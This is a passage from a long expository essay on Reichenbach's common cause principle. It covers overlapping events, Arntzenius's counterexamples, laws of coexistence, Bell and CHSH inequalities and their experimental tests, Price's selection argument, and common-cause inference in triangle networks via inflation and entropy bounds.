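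This is unsurprising, because landing in A is one way of landing in B. David Lewis faced a similar problem in his theory that causes are events without which their effects would not have happened. Someone who had not typed "Lew" would not have typed "Lewis", but typing the first three letters is part of typing the word, not a cause of it. Lewis therefore restricted his theory to *distinct* events, excluding pairs in which one event logically entails the other or includes it in space and time.

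The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Reichenbach's principle needs a similar restriction, but says it is hard to state. Suppose two regions of a dartboard each cover 17% of the board and overlap on 7.3% of it, so neither contains the other. The dart's landing in one region does not seem distinct enough from its landing in the other. But the two actors' illnesses have exactly these probabilities and are clearly distinct.

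We can draw any two correlated events as overlapping regions in a diagram where area represents probability. If overlap made events indistinct, restricting the principle to distinct events would exclude nearly every correlation it is supposed to explain. Requiring that each event can happen without the other is not enough either, because this excludes a region inside another but not two regions that partly overlap.

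The actors' illnesses are distinct events because they happen in two bodies, whereas both dart events are facts about the dart's single position. Distinctness therefore depends on what the events are, and we can't determine it from their probabilities.

### One object with four states

Arntzenius gives an example in which the restriction is harder to apply. An object can be in state 1, 2, 3 or 4. At each step it is equally likely to stay where it is or move to the next state, and the state after 4 is 1. The object has property A in states 2 and 3, and property B in states 2 and 4.

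If many such objects all start in state 1, then after one step about half are still in state 1 and have neither property, and the others are in state 2 and have both. A and B are therefore perfectly correlated, with a covariance of 0.25, even though we know the complete earlier state of every object.

The failure depends on which properties we choose. Let U mean being in state 3 or 4:

| State | A | B | U |
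|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |

Each move from one state to the next, including from 4 back to 1, changes either A or U but never both. Given the previous state, one of them is certain and the other is equally likely to take either value, so they are independent. The same process therefore violates the principle when we describe it with A and B but satisfies it when we describe it with A and U.

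Spohn's framework avoids this problem by applying the principle to variables, such as the state of an object at a certain time. A and B are both statements about one variable, so there is no correlation between variables for a common cause to explain. The dart's position is also a single variable. This seems the right way to treat both examples, since they restrict what counts as a pair of effects without showing that a cause is missing.

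### Sums and differences

Choosing variables isn't always so easy. In another of Arntzenius's examples, A and B are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and they are independent given their common cause. If A and B are equal, their sum D is 2 or −2 and their difference E is 0. If they are unequal, D is 0 and E is 2 or −2. In either case, exactly one of D and E is zero, so they are strongly dependent even when we hold the common cause fixed.

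The correlation coefficient misses this. The covariance of a sum and a difference of independent variables is the variance of the first minus the variance of the second, which is zero here. If the variances differ, the coefficient detects the dependence too. Suppose two unrelated shops have daily sales with standard deviations of €2,000 and €1,000. The total of their sales and the gap between them have a correlation of 0.6. (If A and B are normally distributed with equal variances, their sum and difference really are independent.)

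Glymour and Peter Spirtes once suggested that in such cases D causes E or E causes D. Arntzenius finds this implausible because the two are simultaneous and nothing makes one a better candidate for the cause than the other. The equations alone don't support the objection that D and E are artificial because we defined them from A and B. We could equally well start with D and E and define A as half their sum and B as half their difference.

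The reason to prefer A and B has to come from how the world is arranged. Each shop has its own location, customers and staff. A broken door at one shop directly changes that shop's sales, and so changes both the total and the gap. Something would have to affect both shops equally to change the total without changing the gap. This supports the shops' separate sales as the better variables, although a head office that set one budget for both might make the total more natural.

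Spohn's general condition is that simultaneous variables should be independent once we hold their entire past fixed. If they aren't, we should suspect that our list of variables is incomplete. He shows that, given this condition, the set of all variables that can affect both X and Y screens X off from Y. He says the condition can also be read as a rule about what counts as a single variable.

Spohn denies that this begs the question, since the condition does not state that common causes exist. That is fair about the existence of common causes, but the dispute over the factory and the decaying particle is about whether simultaneous effects are independent given their whole past, and the condition assumes that they are. If we rejected variables *only* because they violated the condition, the principle would be true by definition. The shops example is a better model, because we can explain what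 is wrong with the total and the gap without mentioning their correlation.

### Laws that hold at a single time

Some laws of physics restrict what can exist at the same moment, rather than how one moment leads to the next. According to one of Maxwell's equations, the electric flux through a closed surface (the amount of electric field passing out through it) equals the total charge inside, in suitable units. The charge in a region and the field on its boundary are therefore strictly correlated at every moment. Arntzenius calls such laws **laws of coexistence** and argues that they violate common-cause principles.

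Requiring the correlated quantities to be distinct does not rule out this case. The charge is inside the region and the flux is on its surface, so neither includes the other in space, and only a law of nature connects them. A charge at the centre cannot be causing the field on the surface at the same moment, because no influence travels faster than light.

For most of history, the earlier state of the charges and fields provides a common cause. The charge was already in the region, and the field already surrounded it. Charge can leave only by crossing the surface, which changes the flux. If Gauss's law holds at one time, Maxwell's other equations and the conservation of charge ensure that it holds later. But this explanation assumes the same correlation at the earlier time, which also needs explaining.

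If the universe had a first moment, the regress stops there. The law held at that moment too, as Arntzenius points out, and nothing came before it. Unlike the example of fish and chips and tempura, this single moment provides a series of cases, and so probabilities, because space at that moment contains any number of regions and the flux matches the charge in each.

If there was such a moment, the correlation has neither an earlier common cause nor a direct causal link, and the principle is false as a claim about all physical quantities. This failure is deeper than the one in the factory example, where the two outputs have a common cause but it does not screen them off from each other. Maxwell's equation implies the correlation and so explains it, but the explanation is not causal. Arntzenius says the same problem arises for other laws of coexistence, including Newton's law of gravitation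 and Pauli's exclusion principle, which prevents two electrons from being in the same quantum state.

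## Measurements on entangled particles

Two particles are **entangled** when their joint quantum state is neither a pair of separate states nor a random mixture of such pairs. Measurements on them can be correlated at any distance. In 1944 Reichenbach proved that any description of a particle fuller than the standard quantum one would involve "causal anomalies". But as Cavalcanti and Lal point out, he considered only single systems, and he does not seem to have realised that entangled pairs would threaten his own common-cause principle.

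### Two settings on each side

A source sends one particle of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob, as physicists traditionally name the two experimenters. Each of them picks one of two settings at random, makes that measurement and gets either +1 or −1. They might measure spin, for example, with each setting being a direction. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, describe a version in which Alice's two directions are at right angles and Bob's lie at 45 degrees to them. Quantum mechanics then predicts:

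| Alice's setting | Bob's setting | Same result | Different results | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 15% | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 85% | 15% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 85% | 15% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 85% | −0.71 |

The last column is the probability of equal results minus the probability of different ones. It is also the correlation coefficient, because +1 and −1 are equally common on each side. Adding the first three correlations and subtracting the fourth gives S, here 2√2, or about 2.83. According to *Automated generation of photonic circuits for Bell tests with homodyne measurements* (2024), this is the highest value quantum mechanics allows.

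Alice's and Bob's results, each taken alone, look like tosses of a fair coin whatever the other person does, so neither can use the particles to send the other a message.

Every pair starts in the same quantum state, so these correlations remain when we hold that state fixed. The state does not screen off the results from each other, just as Cartwright's factory did not screen off the chemical from the pollutant. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that, under some plausible assumptions, no fuller description of the cause than the quantum state could screen off the results either.

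### Why a common cause cannot exceed 2

Let λ be the complete common cause, which can include anything in the shared past of the two measurements. Arntzenius, in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, sets out the assumptions in roughly this form:

- **Screening off:** given λ and both settings, the two results are independent.
- **Locality:** given λ, the probability of each result depends on the setting on its own side but not on the distant one.
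- **Independent settings:** λ has the same probabilities whichever settings Alice and Bob choose.

Screening off and locality together give Bell's condition of **factorisability**,

p(A and B | a, b, λ) = p(A | a, λ) p(B | b, λ),

where A and B are the results and a and b are the settings.

For a given λ, let A₀ and A₁ be Alice's average results with her two settings, and B₀ and B₁ Bob's. All four lie between −1 and 1. Factorisability makes the average product of the two results equal to the product of their averages, so the value of S for this λ is

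A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

This can't exceed |B₀ + B₁| + |B₀ − B₁|, which is twice the larger of |B₀| and |B₁| and therefore at most 2. Because λ has the same probabilities for all settings, the S that Alice and Bob observe is an average of these values, so it can't exceed 2 either.

John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published the CHSH inequality in 1969. *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) notes that no real experiment could verify the perfect correlations that Bell's original inequality assumed.

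The bound is easier to see if λ fixes every result in advance. To match the pattern in the table every time, the particles would need A₀ = B₀, A₀ = B₁, A₁ = B₀ and A₁ ≠ B₁. The three equations imply A₁ = B₁, so any set of predetermined results fails for at least one of the four combinations of settings. Such results can therefore match the pattern at most 75% of the time, whereas the entangled particles reach 85%.

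An ordinary common cause can explain some correlations between entangled particles. Suppose Alice and Bob each measure one particle of a pair, choosing between the same two directions at right angles. Their results always agree if they choose the same direction and are independent if they don't. Two coin tosses at the source could produce this pattern, with the first toss fixing both particles' results for one direction and the second fixing them for the other.

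Wood and Spekkens use this comparison to show a limitation of methods that discover causes from independences. Apart from coincidental ones that disappear if the state changes slightly, both experiments have the same independences: the two settings are independent of each other, and each result is independent of the distant setting given the local one. An algorithm that uses only independences must therefore suggest the same causes for both, even though an ordinary common cause can explain only the experiment with the weaker correlations.

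### Testing the bound

A convincing test has to rule out more ordinary explanations for a value above 2. *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios* (2026) discusses the main ones. If the measurements are too close together or too slow, a signal no faster than light could carry the distant setting to one particle. The source might influence the settings. The experiment might miss some particles. The first experiment to violate a Bell inequality collected data for 200 hours, but did not rule out missed particles or signals between the two sides as explanations.

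Missed particles can turn the experiment into a case of selection. Suppose each pair carries instructions that fail for one combination of settings, and each of the four combinations is equally likely to be the one that fails. If Alice's particle goes undetected whenever she chooses her setting from that combination, the failures disappear from the record. Half of the runs remain, and in those S is 4, well above the quantum value, even though an ordinary common cause fixed every result.

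Physicists have closed these loopholes simultaneously in experiments with photons, atoms and electron spins in diamond. In 2023, *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits* reported a test on two circuits 30 metres apart, a distance light covers in about 100 nanoseconds. Over more than a million trials, S was 2.0747 ± 0.0033. If the bound of 2 held, the probability of results this extreme would be less than 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

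*Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints* (2026) reported a higher value, 2.583 ± 0.002, from about 1.9 million detected pairs. But the experimenters discarded runs in which a detector did not respond, so they had to assume that the detected pairs were a fair sample. The lower value from the superconducting circuits doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is stronger evidence against a common cause that screens off the results.

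### Which part of the principle is in trouble

The experiments show that the assumptions behind the bound can't all be true, but they don't show which one is false. Reichenbach's principle supplies only some of those assumptions, so anyone who accepts faster-than-light influences can keep the whole principle.

If there are no such influences and the settings are independent of λ, screening off is the part of the principle that fails. The requirement that correlations have a causal explanation may still hold, because the particles have a shared origin. *Quantum causal models via QBism* (2018) makes the same distinction. According to the paper, the rule that quantum systems with independent causal histories are initially uncorrelated is widely accepted, while the requirement that probabilities factorise given the common causes is controversial.

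Van Fraassen gives up the demand for a causal explanation as well. This removes the conflict with relativity, but Cavalcanti and Lal find it too extreme because so much scientific practice relies on the principle. Anyone who follows van Fraassen still has to explain why correlations without causes appear in these experiments but not, for example, between the results of unrelated laboratories.

### Influences faster than light

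According to Price, the philosopher Tim Maudlin is among those who think one measurement directly affects the other. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics shows how this could work. In it, particles always have definite positions, and the quantum state guides them. The setting of the first measurement affects the result of the second through the quantum state.

Bohm's theory conflicts with relativity, according to which observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant measurements came first. The theory requires there to be a fact about the order, and therefore a preferred frame of reference that no experiment can detect.

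Wood and Spekkens raise another objection, which a simple model illustrates. Suppose a fair coin toss at the source determines Alice's result. Bob's result has an 85% chance of being the opposite of hers if both use setting 1, and an 85% chance of matching hers otherwise. This model reproduces the table, but it requires Alice's setting to affect Bob's particle. Bob doesn't notice this effect, because he still gets +1 half the time.

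If the coin gave +1 on 60% of tosses, Bob's setting 1 would give +1 57% of the time when Alice used setting 0, but 43% of the time when she used setting 1. She could then send him a message faster than light by repeating the same setting. The influence stays hidden only because the coin is exactly fair, just as each switch of the staircase lamp was uncorrelated with the lamp only because the other switch was up exactly half the time.

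This violation of faithfulness is called **fine-tuning**. Wood and Spekkens argue that any classical causal graph without loops that reproduces these correlations must be fine-tuned. Their argument covers both **superdeterminism**, in which something in the past affects both the particles and the experimenters' choice of settings, and **retrocausality**, in which the choice of settings affects the particles' earlier state. Both can avoid faster-than-light influences, but the arrows they add should also produce correlations that nobody observes.

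The cruise control example shows that a mechanism can maintain a violation of faithfulness, so the violation doesn't have to be a coincidence. Antony Valentini proposes such a mechanism for Bohm's theory. Particles settle into a statistical equilibrium in which the influences between them can't carry messages. Since equilibrium is never quite perfect, small departures from it should in principle allow faster-than-light messages. Valentini accepts this and has suggested where the departures might be largest.

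Other supporters of Bohm's theory treat the impossibility of sending such messages as a basic feature of the theory, which leaves the fine-tuning without a dynamical explanation. The fine-tuning argument therefore does not refute direct influence, but supporters of direct influence also have to explain the fine-tuning.

### Relations that belong to the pair

Harvey Brown and Christopher Timpson suggest that Reichenbach left out a type of explanation. In a passage that Price quotes, they say that correlations can result from "irreducible relational properties holding between the systems". On this account, the pair has a property that does not follow from the two particles' individual properties, and which developed by local processes from an earlier state of the whole.

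On this view, a complete description of each particle need not be a complete description of the pair. Brown and Timpson apply this view to the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Bell's assumption that each measurement has a single result also fails in this interpretation.

Arntzenius similarly treated a flock of birds as one system, but any unexplained correlation could be explained away like this. That risk is smaller for entangled particles because quantum mechanics specifies how to produce the joint state and predicts from it how strong the correlations will be for every pair of measurement settings.

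In *Bell's theorem*, Beck (2026) argues that failures of factorisation are not a reliable sign of distant causation. If we measure the spin of a single particle in one direction and then in another, the results are correlated in the same way as those of an entangled pair, apart from a change of sign. This is not mysterious, because the first measurement alters the particle. Beck suggests that Alice's measurement reveals what Bob's particle would have shown if measured in her direction, so together they reconstruct the single-particle experiment.

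The comparison explains less than it seems to, because in the single-particle experiment the earlier measurement can affect the later one, and a local explanation of Alice's and Bob's results has to avoid that kind of influence. Bell knew of the single-particle case and thought it irrelevant for this reason. Beck also doesn't say what local hidden variables lack that prevents them from reproducing the quantum results.

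### Common causes without factorisation

The simplest way to keep common causes without factorisation is to call the particles' joint quantum state the common cause, although it does not screen off the results from each other. Cavalcanti and Lal object that the state alone does not determine the correlations, which also depend on measurement settings that Alice and Bob may choose for reasons outside their shared past.

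The effect of an ordinary common cause can also depend on local conditions. Tainted food might make an actor ill only if he was already tired, but we can say how the food and his tiredness affect him without mentioning the other actor. The quantum state, by contrast, gives the probability of each *pair* of results for each *pair* of settings, and Bell's theorem shows that we can't divide these probabilities into separate accounts for Alice and Bob.

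Allen and colleagues therefore look for a condition to replace factorisation. They start by asking why a classical common cause should screen off its effects from each other. Suppose that X is the complete common cause of Y and Z, and that everything is ultimately deterministic. Then X and one set of further causes determine Y, and X and a second set determine Z. The two sets have no causal connection, so by the first part of Reichenbach's principle they are independent. Once we hold X fixed, only these independent causes can vary, so Y and Z are independent.

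In the quantum version, Allen and colleagues replace determinism with unitary evolution, in which the quantum state of a complete system at one time fixes its state at any later time. They prove that a quantum system A can be the complete common cause of systems B and C exactly when

ρ(BC | A) = ρ(B | A) ρ(C | A).

This condition looks like screening off, but each ρ is a matrix instead of a probability. The matrix ρ(B | A) describes how the state of B depends on the state of A. The two matrices on the right must commute. If all the matrices are diagonal, the condition becomes the classical one.

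In the simplest case, A consists of two parts, one of which becomes B and the other C. The parts may be entangled, as when a source sends entangled particles to Alice and Bob. The condition holds, but Alice and Bob's measurement results can violate the CHSH inequality.

Not every operation meets the condition. One that fails turns a particle in state 0 into two in state 0, and a particle in state 1 into two in state 1, while preserving any quantum combination of these states. The original particle seems to account for everything the two outputs share, but the operation also needs a blank second particle, and in quantum mechanics the blank acts back on the original. Both outputs therefore depend on the blank too, so the original is not their complete common cause.

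This approach no longer treats a common cause as a variable whose value we can hold fixed to make its effects independent. In return, it avoids fine-tuning, because the graph has no arrow from Alice's setting to Bob's result and their independence follows from the graph, as it would in an ordinary causal graph. Calling something a cause still has definite implications, but they differ from those of Reichenbach's principle.

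Gábor Hofer-Szabó and Péter Vecsernyés instead keep a form of factorisation but give up the law of total probability, under which the overall probabilities are averages over the possible values of the cause. Cavalcanti and Lal prove that this definition is far too generous, because any complete set of mutually exclusive states in which the particles are not entangled counts as a common cause of any quantum correlation between them. They compare this to explaining simultaneous outbreaks of a rare disease by saying that the correlation might not have occurred.

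### Separate common causes

The derivation of the CHSH inequality uses a single common cause, λ, for all four combinations of settings. Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó point out that Reichenbach's principle requires only that each correlation have a common cause. Any one correlation can have a hidden common cause, by the theorems on extending probability spaces, but different correlations can't always share one.

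Whether separate common causes are possible here depends on what else we require of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes weaker and stronger conditions:

| | Weaker condition | Stronger condition |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | The distant setting does not change the probability of a result | The same holds when we also hold the hidden common cause fixed |
| No conspiracy | Each common cause is independent of the choice of settings whose correlation it explains | Every combination of common causes is independent of every combination of settings |

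Separate common causes can meet both weaker conditions, but no common causes can meet both stronger ones. *On an attempt to resolve the EPR-Bell paradox* constructs common causes that satisfy the usual locality requirements, but some combinations of these causes are correlated with the choice of measurements.

The stronger conditions concern events that nobody has observed, so experiments can't test them directly. The encyclopedia correctly concludes that the correlations are not strictly empirical evidence against the principle, but this is a weak defence. A medical trial also relies on an untestable assumption of this kind, that the coin toss assigning patients to treatments is independent of every combination of their hidden characteristics. If we rejected such assumptions whenever they caused problems, we could learn nothing from random assignment.

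Arntzenius objects that it is hard to see how the separate common causes could all exist without combining into a single λ, which he says would screen off every correlation. That last claim doesn't follow, because adding detail to a cause that screens off a correlation can bring the correlation back. But the objection holds without it. If all the separate causes exist, so does their combination, and Bell's theorem implies that this combination must either fail to screen off some correlation, violate locality or be correlated with the settings.

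Hovhannisyan and colleagues defend separate common causes by pointing out that Alice and Bob make each combination of measurements on different pairs of particles. But the source prepares all the pairs in the same way, and Alice and Bob can choose their settings after the particles have left. Whatever the particles carry must therefore suit all four combinations.

The same paper finds a further difficulty with identical particles, such as two electrons, even when there is only one kind of measurement. A common cause that acts in the same way on both particles, as it seems natural to require, cannot explain results that are always opposite. If the cause gives both particles the same probability of +1, and the results are independent given the cause, they must sometimes agree. The paper concludes that either the particles differ in some hidden way or no single common cause that acts on them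 in the same way can explain all their correlations.

### Price's selection argument

In *Retrieving the Baby*, Price argues that correlations between entangled particles belong with selection effects, which Reichenbach's principle does not cover. If so, explaining them requires neither a common cause nor a faster-than-light influence.

He starts with a classical imitation. Alice and Bob each choose a setting, toss a coin for a result, and send both to Charlie. If Charlie keeps 85% of the cases that fit the pattern in the table and 15% of the others, S is 2.83 among the cases he keeps, though it is zero among all the cases. Charlie can instead sort every case into one of four groups, each with the correlations of a different entangled state.

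Real particles can show the same pattern. If a source produces one of four standard entangled states with equal probability, Alice's and Bob's results are uncorrelated overall but correlated among the pairs in each state. Choosing a state then looks like selecting a hopper. The obvious objection is that someone had to mix the four states artificially to remove the correlation.

Price answers this with **entanglement swapping**. Two separate sources each produce an entangled pair. One particle from each pair goes to a device that measures the two jointly and gives one of four equally likely results. The other two particles go to Alice and Bob. Their results are correlated among the runs in which the joint measurement gave the same result, but uncorrelated over all runs, without anyone having to mix anything to make them so.

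Price extends this to an ordinary experiment with one source through what he calls the Time-Symmetry Conjecture. Many physicists and philosophers trace the familiar differences between past and future to the universe's highly ordered beginning. Price suggests that without that beginning, the four possible starting states of an ordinary pair would be equally likely, as the four final results are in entanglement swapping. An experimenter who prepares one state is therefore selecting from a larger, natural collection, most of which never exists.

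On Price's account, factorisability fails even though no influence travels faster than light, and the measurement settings need not depend on hidden causes. He thinks Bell was wrong to assume that probabilities must factorise if all causes are local, because that leaves out selection.

The conjecture is the weakest step in the argument, and Price assumes it here, referring readers to his work with Ken Wharton for a defence. The whole argument depends on it, because his minimal definition of a selection effect requires only that a correlation differ between a whole collection and some part of it. Almost any correlation meets that definition if we pool the cases that show it with cases that show the opposite correlation.

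One of Price's own examples shows the problem with his definition of a selection effect. A factory makes some ordinary coins and some with two heads or two tails. The two faces are uncorrelated across all the coins, but ordinary coins always have different faces. The correlation among ordinary coins meets his definition, yet it has an obvious common cause in the way the factory makes them.

Price accepts that selection does not rule out a common cause, and claims only that it removes the need to find one. Even this claim seems too strong, because "we selected the ordinary coins" does not fully explain why their faces differ.

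The timing also differs from ordinary selection. Charlie sorts the cases after seeing the results, whereas an experimenter normally prepares the particles before anyone chooses a setting. Price admits that, by ordinary standards, the prepared state is not a common effect of the later measurements. It could be one only in a world without the usual difference between past and future. His argument shows a similarity between entangled states and colliders, but it doesn't yet show that the correlations need no other explanation.

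### The shared past in quantum field theory

Quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics with special relativity, assigns measurable quantities to regions of space and time. It predicts many correlations between regions too far apart for any signal to connect them in time. Its probability spaces are atomless, so the theory contains a common cause for each of these correlations. This does not contradict Bell's theorem, because different correlations may have different common causes.

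But a common cause of two measurement results should also lie where the pasts of the two measurement regions overlap. A region's past consists of every event from which something travelling no faster than light could reach it. Rédei and Stephen Summers proved that common causes exist in the union of the two pasts, but part of such a cause could lie outside the overlap, where it could affect only one of the results.

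According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether every such correlation in the theory has a common cause in the shared past. The usual axioms may be too weak to settle it. Proving that they are too weak would require constructing one model of the axioms in which every such correlation has such a cause and another in which some do not, and even a single model is very hard to construct.

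## Three or more variables with only pairwise common causes

Reichenbach's principle applies to two correlated things at a time. Even the general version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which allows any number of common causes, covers the correlation between only two variables. If A, B and C are all correlated with one another and none causes another, the principle requires a common cause for each pair, but it does not require one common to all three.

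Suppose Reichenbach's theatre troupe has three actors, and each pair shares one meal a day. A and B have breakfast together, A and C have lunch, and B and C have dinner. The three restaurants serve bad food independently of one another. Any two actors' illnesses can then be correlated, although no meal is common to all three. Physicists call this arrangement of three variables, with an independent source for each pair, the **triangle**.

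A source shared by two variables must not affect the third, even indirectly. If B caught something at breakfast and gave it to C at dinner, the breakfast would be a common cause of all three illnesses.

### Why the triangle rules out perfect agreement

Suppose that every night the actors are either all ill or all well, with equal probability. The triangle can't produce this pattern.

If the breakfast is held fixed, A's health varies only with the lunch and A's own luck, and B's only with the dinner and B's own luck, so A and B are independent given the breakfast. But two independent variables that always match can't vary, so the breakfast alone must determine whether A is ill. A also always matches C, so by the same reasoning the lunch alone must determine whether A is ill. Since breakfast and lunch are independent, A's illness is independent of itself. Its probability p then equals p × p,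 so p is 0 or 1. The three actors can therefore always match only if all three are always ill or all three are always well.

Wolfe, Spekkens and Fritz (2016), in *The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, prove the same thing by changing one connection in the triangle. If A has breakfast at another restaurant of exactly the same kind, A and C still share lunch, so they still always match, and so do B and C. A and B must then match too, but they no longer share a meal, so their illnesses should be independent. This proof makes no assumption about what the sources send, so it also covers sources of entangled particles.

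Wolfe and colleagues call this method **inflation**, because it adds copies of parts of the causal graph. They also use it to exclude a weaker pattern, in which exactly one actor is ill each night and each is ill equally often. Add three more actors:

- A′ joins A and C for lunch but has breakfast elsewhere.
- B′ joins A and B for breakfast but has dinner elsewhere.
- C′ joins B and C for dinner but has lunch elsewhere.

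The new actors share no meals with one another, so all three are ill on one night in 27. A′ and C are related just as A and C were, so they are never ill together, and the same is true of B′ and A, and of C′ and B. On the nights when all three new actors are ill, A, B and C must all be well, which contradicts the pattern. This proof requires a third person at each meal, so it applies to food but not directly to entangled particles, whose states nobody can copy.

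*The Inflation Technique Completely Solves the Causal Compatibility Problem* (2017) turns the method into a general test. With enough copies, the test can rule out any set of probabilities that the triangle can't approximate arbitrarily closely.

Tests that look only for independences can't distinguish the triangle, where each pair of variables has its own common cause, from a single cause common to all three, because neither structure implies any independences among A, B and C. The rank tests for hidden causes in linear models need at least four variables. As with Bell's theorem, the evidence is the strength of the correlations.

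### How much agreement is possible

Suppose each meal is good with probability 0.707 (1/√2), and an actor is well only if both of his meals are good. Each actor is then well half the time. The possible nights are:

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three well | 35% |
| All three ill | 21% |
| One well, two ill | 44% |

Every pair has a correlation of 0.41, and all three actors agree on 56% of nights, compared with 25% if they were independent.

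*Constraints on nonlocality in networks from no-signalling and independence* (Gisin, Bancal and colleagues, 2019) gives this model and also shows that no source of any kind could do better. In the proof, A secretly replaces part of the triangle with extra devices, turning it into a six-device ring of A, B, C and a copy of each. B and C must not be able to notice, because otherwise A could send them a message faster than light. Neighbours in the ring must therefore have the same correlations as in the triangle, while devices that share no source must be independent.

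Some correlations would give certain results around the ring a negative probability, so they are impossible. If A, B and C each behave like a fair coin, the remaining correlations satisfy

(1 − |r(AB)|)² ≥ r(AC)² + r(BC)²,

where r is the correlation coefficient. If all three correlations are equal, they can be at most √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, C can have a correlation of at most 0.14 with both. If A and B always agree, C must be uncorrelated with either.

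The inequality also implies that three fair coins in a triangle can all agree at most 56% of the time. This is slightly more than the 50% they reach when A and B copy their shared source and C is a separate coin toss.

The limit is slightly higher for continuous variables. If each of three standardised variables depends on its two sources with weights of 0.707, the trek rule gives every pair a correlation of 0.5.

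### Dependence that no pair shows

The three variables in a triangle can depend on one another even though every pair is independent. Suppose each source is a fair coin toss and each variable records whether the two coins it receives match. If A's coins match and B's coins match, all three coins are the same, so C's match too. In general, any two of the variables determine the third.

The mathematician Sergei Bernstein gave an example with this pattern. Uffink (1999) discusses it as a problem for extending Reichenbach's principle to more than two events in *The Principle of the Common Cause Faces the Bernstein Paradox*. The original principle doesn't apply, because no two of the variables are correlated. Their joint dependence still seems to need a causal explanation, but that explanation doesn't require a cause common to all three.

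Steudel and Ay (2010), in *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors*, found this "somewhat surprising". Perfect agreement among three variables requires a cause that affects all three, but this more intricate kind of dependence does not.

### Shared information and common ancestors

Steudel and Ay measure dependence with entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Three independent fair coins have a joint entropy of 3 bits, but three that always agree have a joint entropy of 1 bit, because the result of one gives the results of the other two.

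A variable's **ancestors** are its direct and indirect causes. Steudel and Ay also count each variable as its own ancestor, which covers the case where one of the variables causes the others. Their theorem says that if

(sum of the separate entropies) / c > joint entropy,

then more than c of the variables share an ancestor. Roughly speaking, if no ancestor reaches more than c variables, adding up the separate entropies counts each piece of information at most c times.

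For three fair coins and c = 2, the threshold is 3/2 = 1.5 bits:

| Three fair coins | Joint entropy | Can the triangle produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 bits | Yes |
| Illnesses from shared meals | 2.22 bits | Yes |
| Any two determine the third | 2 bits | Yes |
| Always agree | 1 bit | No |

The theorem also gives a minimum for the entropy of the shared ancestors. For n variables, it is c/(n − c) times the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. For three coins that always agree, this is 2 × 0.5 = 1 bit, the entropy of one shared coin toss.

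With more variables, we can sometimes infer that several share an ancestor even when we can't infer that all do. For example, the individual entropies of ten fair coins add up to 10 bits. If their joint entropy is below 5 bits, at least three of the coins share an ancestor. Below 2.5 bits, at least five do, and below 1.11 bits, all ten do.

The test is easy to apply, but it misses many cases. Suppose three fair coins usually agree, and the six ways of disagreeing are equally likely. Their joint entropy falls below 1.5 bits only if they agree more than about 93% of the time, but the triangle can't produce agreement above 56%. The test also misses the pattern with exactly one ill actor, which the triangle can't produce, because, as Wolfe and colleagues point out, the triangle can produce other probabilities with the same entropies.

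Steudel and Ay's approach also works for single objects, to which we may have no way of assigning probabilities. For these, it replaces entropy with the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the object. Nobody can calculate that length in general, but a file-compression program gives an estimate. If three manuscripts compress to 100 kilobytes each but to well under 150 kilobytes together, they probably have an ancestor common to all three.

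This gives a numerical form to Russell's idea that things with the same complex structure probably share an origin. The structure must really be complex. If two strings both list the first hundred binary digits of π, their agreement is weak evidence of a shared source, because a short program can print those digits.

### The coordination principle

Steudel and Ay's theorem implies that any number of variables that always agree on a random result must have an ancestor common to all of them, but it assumes classical causes. In two papers from May 2026, *Coordination Requires a Common Cause in Quantum Theory* and its longer companion, *A missing causal principle*, Centeno, Coquet and colleagues ask whether the same is true of other kinds of causes. They propose the **coordination principle**, which says that parties who agree perfectly on a random result must all share a common cause.

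The difficult case starts with four parties, A, B, C and D, and four sources, each reaching a different set of three parties. Six stations, one for each pair of parties, lie between the sources and the parties. The station for A and B receives an input from each of the two sources that reach both A and B, processes the two inputs together, and sends one output to A and another to B.

The stations make no difference with classical information, because the sources could send copies of everything to the parties, who could do the processing themselves. Quantum states can't be copied, so the stations might help. Earlier proofs for four or more parties had left out the stations.

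Centeno and colleagues rewire this network so that A and B, B and C, and C and D are each related as before, but A and D share no source. Some sources would then have to send the same particle to two stations at once, so nobody could measure both A and C, or both B and D, in the same run. Even if A always matches B, and B always matches C, it therefore doesn't follow that A matches C.

The mathematics of quantum theory closes this gap. It represents "A gets 0" by an operator, which turns the vector for the particles' state into another vector. If A and B always agree on a fair coin toss, the squared length of the difference between A's vector and B's is

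p(A = 0) − 2p(A = 0 and B = 0) + p(B = 0) = 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0.

The two vectors are therefore identical. The same is true of B and C, and of C and D, so A's vector is identical to D's. A and D would then both get 0 half the time. But they share no source, so they should both get 0 only a quarter of the time. The companion paper extends this proof to any number of parties with a longer chain.

### Allowing for noise

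No real parties agree perfectly, so Centeno and colleagues also derive an inequality that tolerates some disagreement. If each party's results are like a fair coin, and there is no cause common to all four, quantum theory requires

r(AB) + r(BC) + r(CD) ≤ 3√3/2 ≈ 2.60.

With perfect agreement, the three correlations would sum to 3. The bound follows from treating each correlation as the cosine of an angle, with 0° for perfect agreement and 90° for independence. In the rewired network, A and D are 90° apart, so the three angles between them must add up to at least 90°. The sum of the correlations is largest when each angle is 30°, which makes each correlation about 0.866.

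If each of the three pairs agrees more than 93.3% of the time, the four parties must share a common cause. For ten parties, the threshold is 99.2%, because small disagreements can add up over more steps.

These thresholds are higher than necessary. For three parties, the same method would allow two of the pairs to have correlations of 0.71, whereas Gisin and colleagues' inequality allows at most 0.5. Centeno and colleagues say stricter bounds are possible, but the calculations quickly become too large for current computers.

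### A theory that breaks the principle

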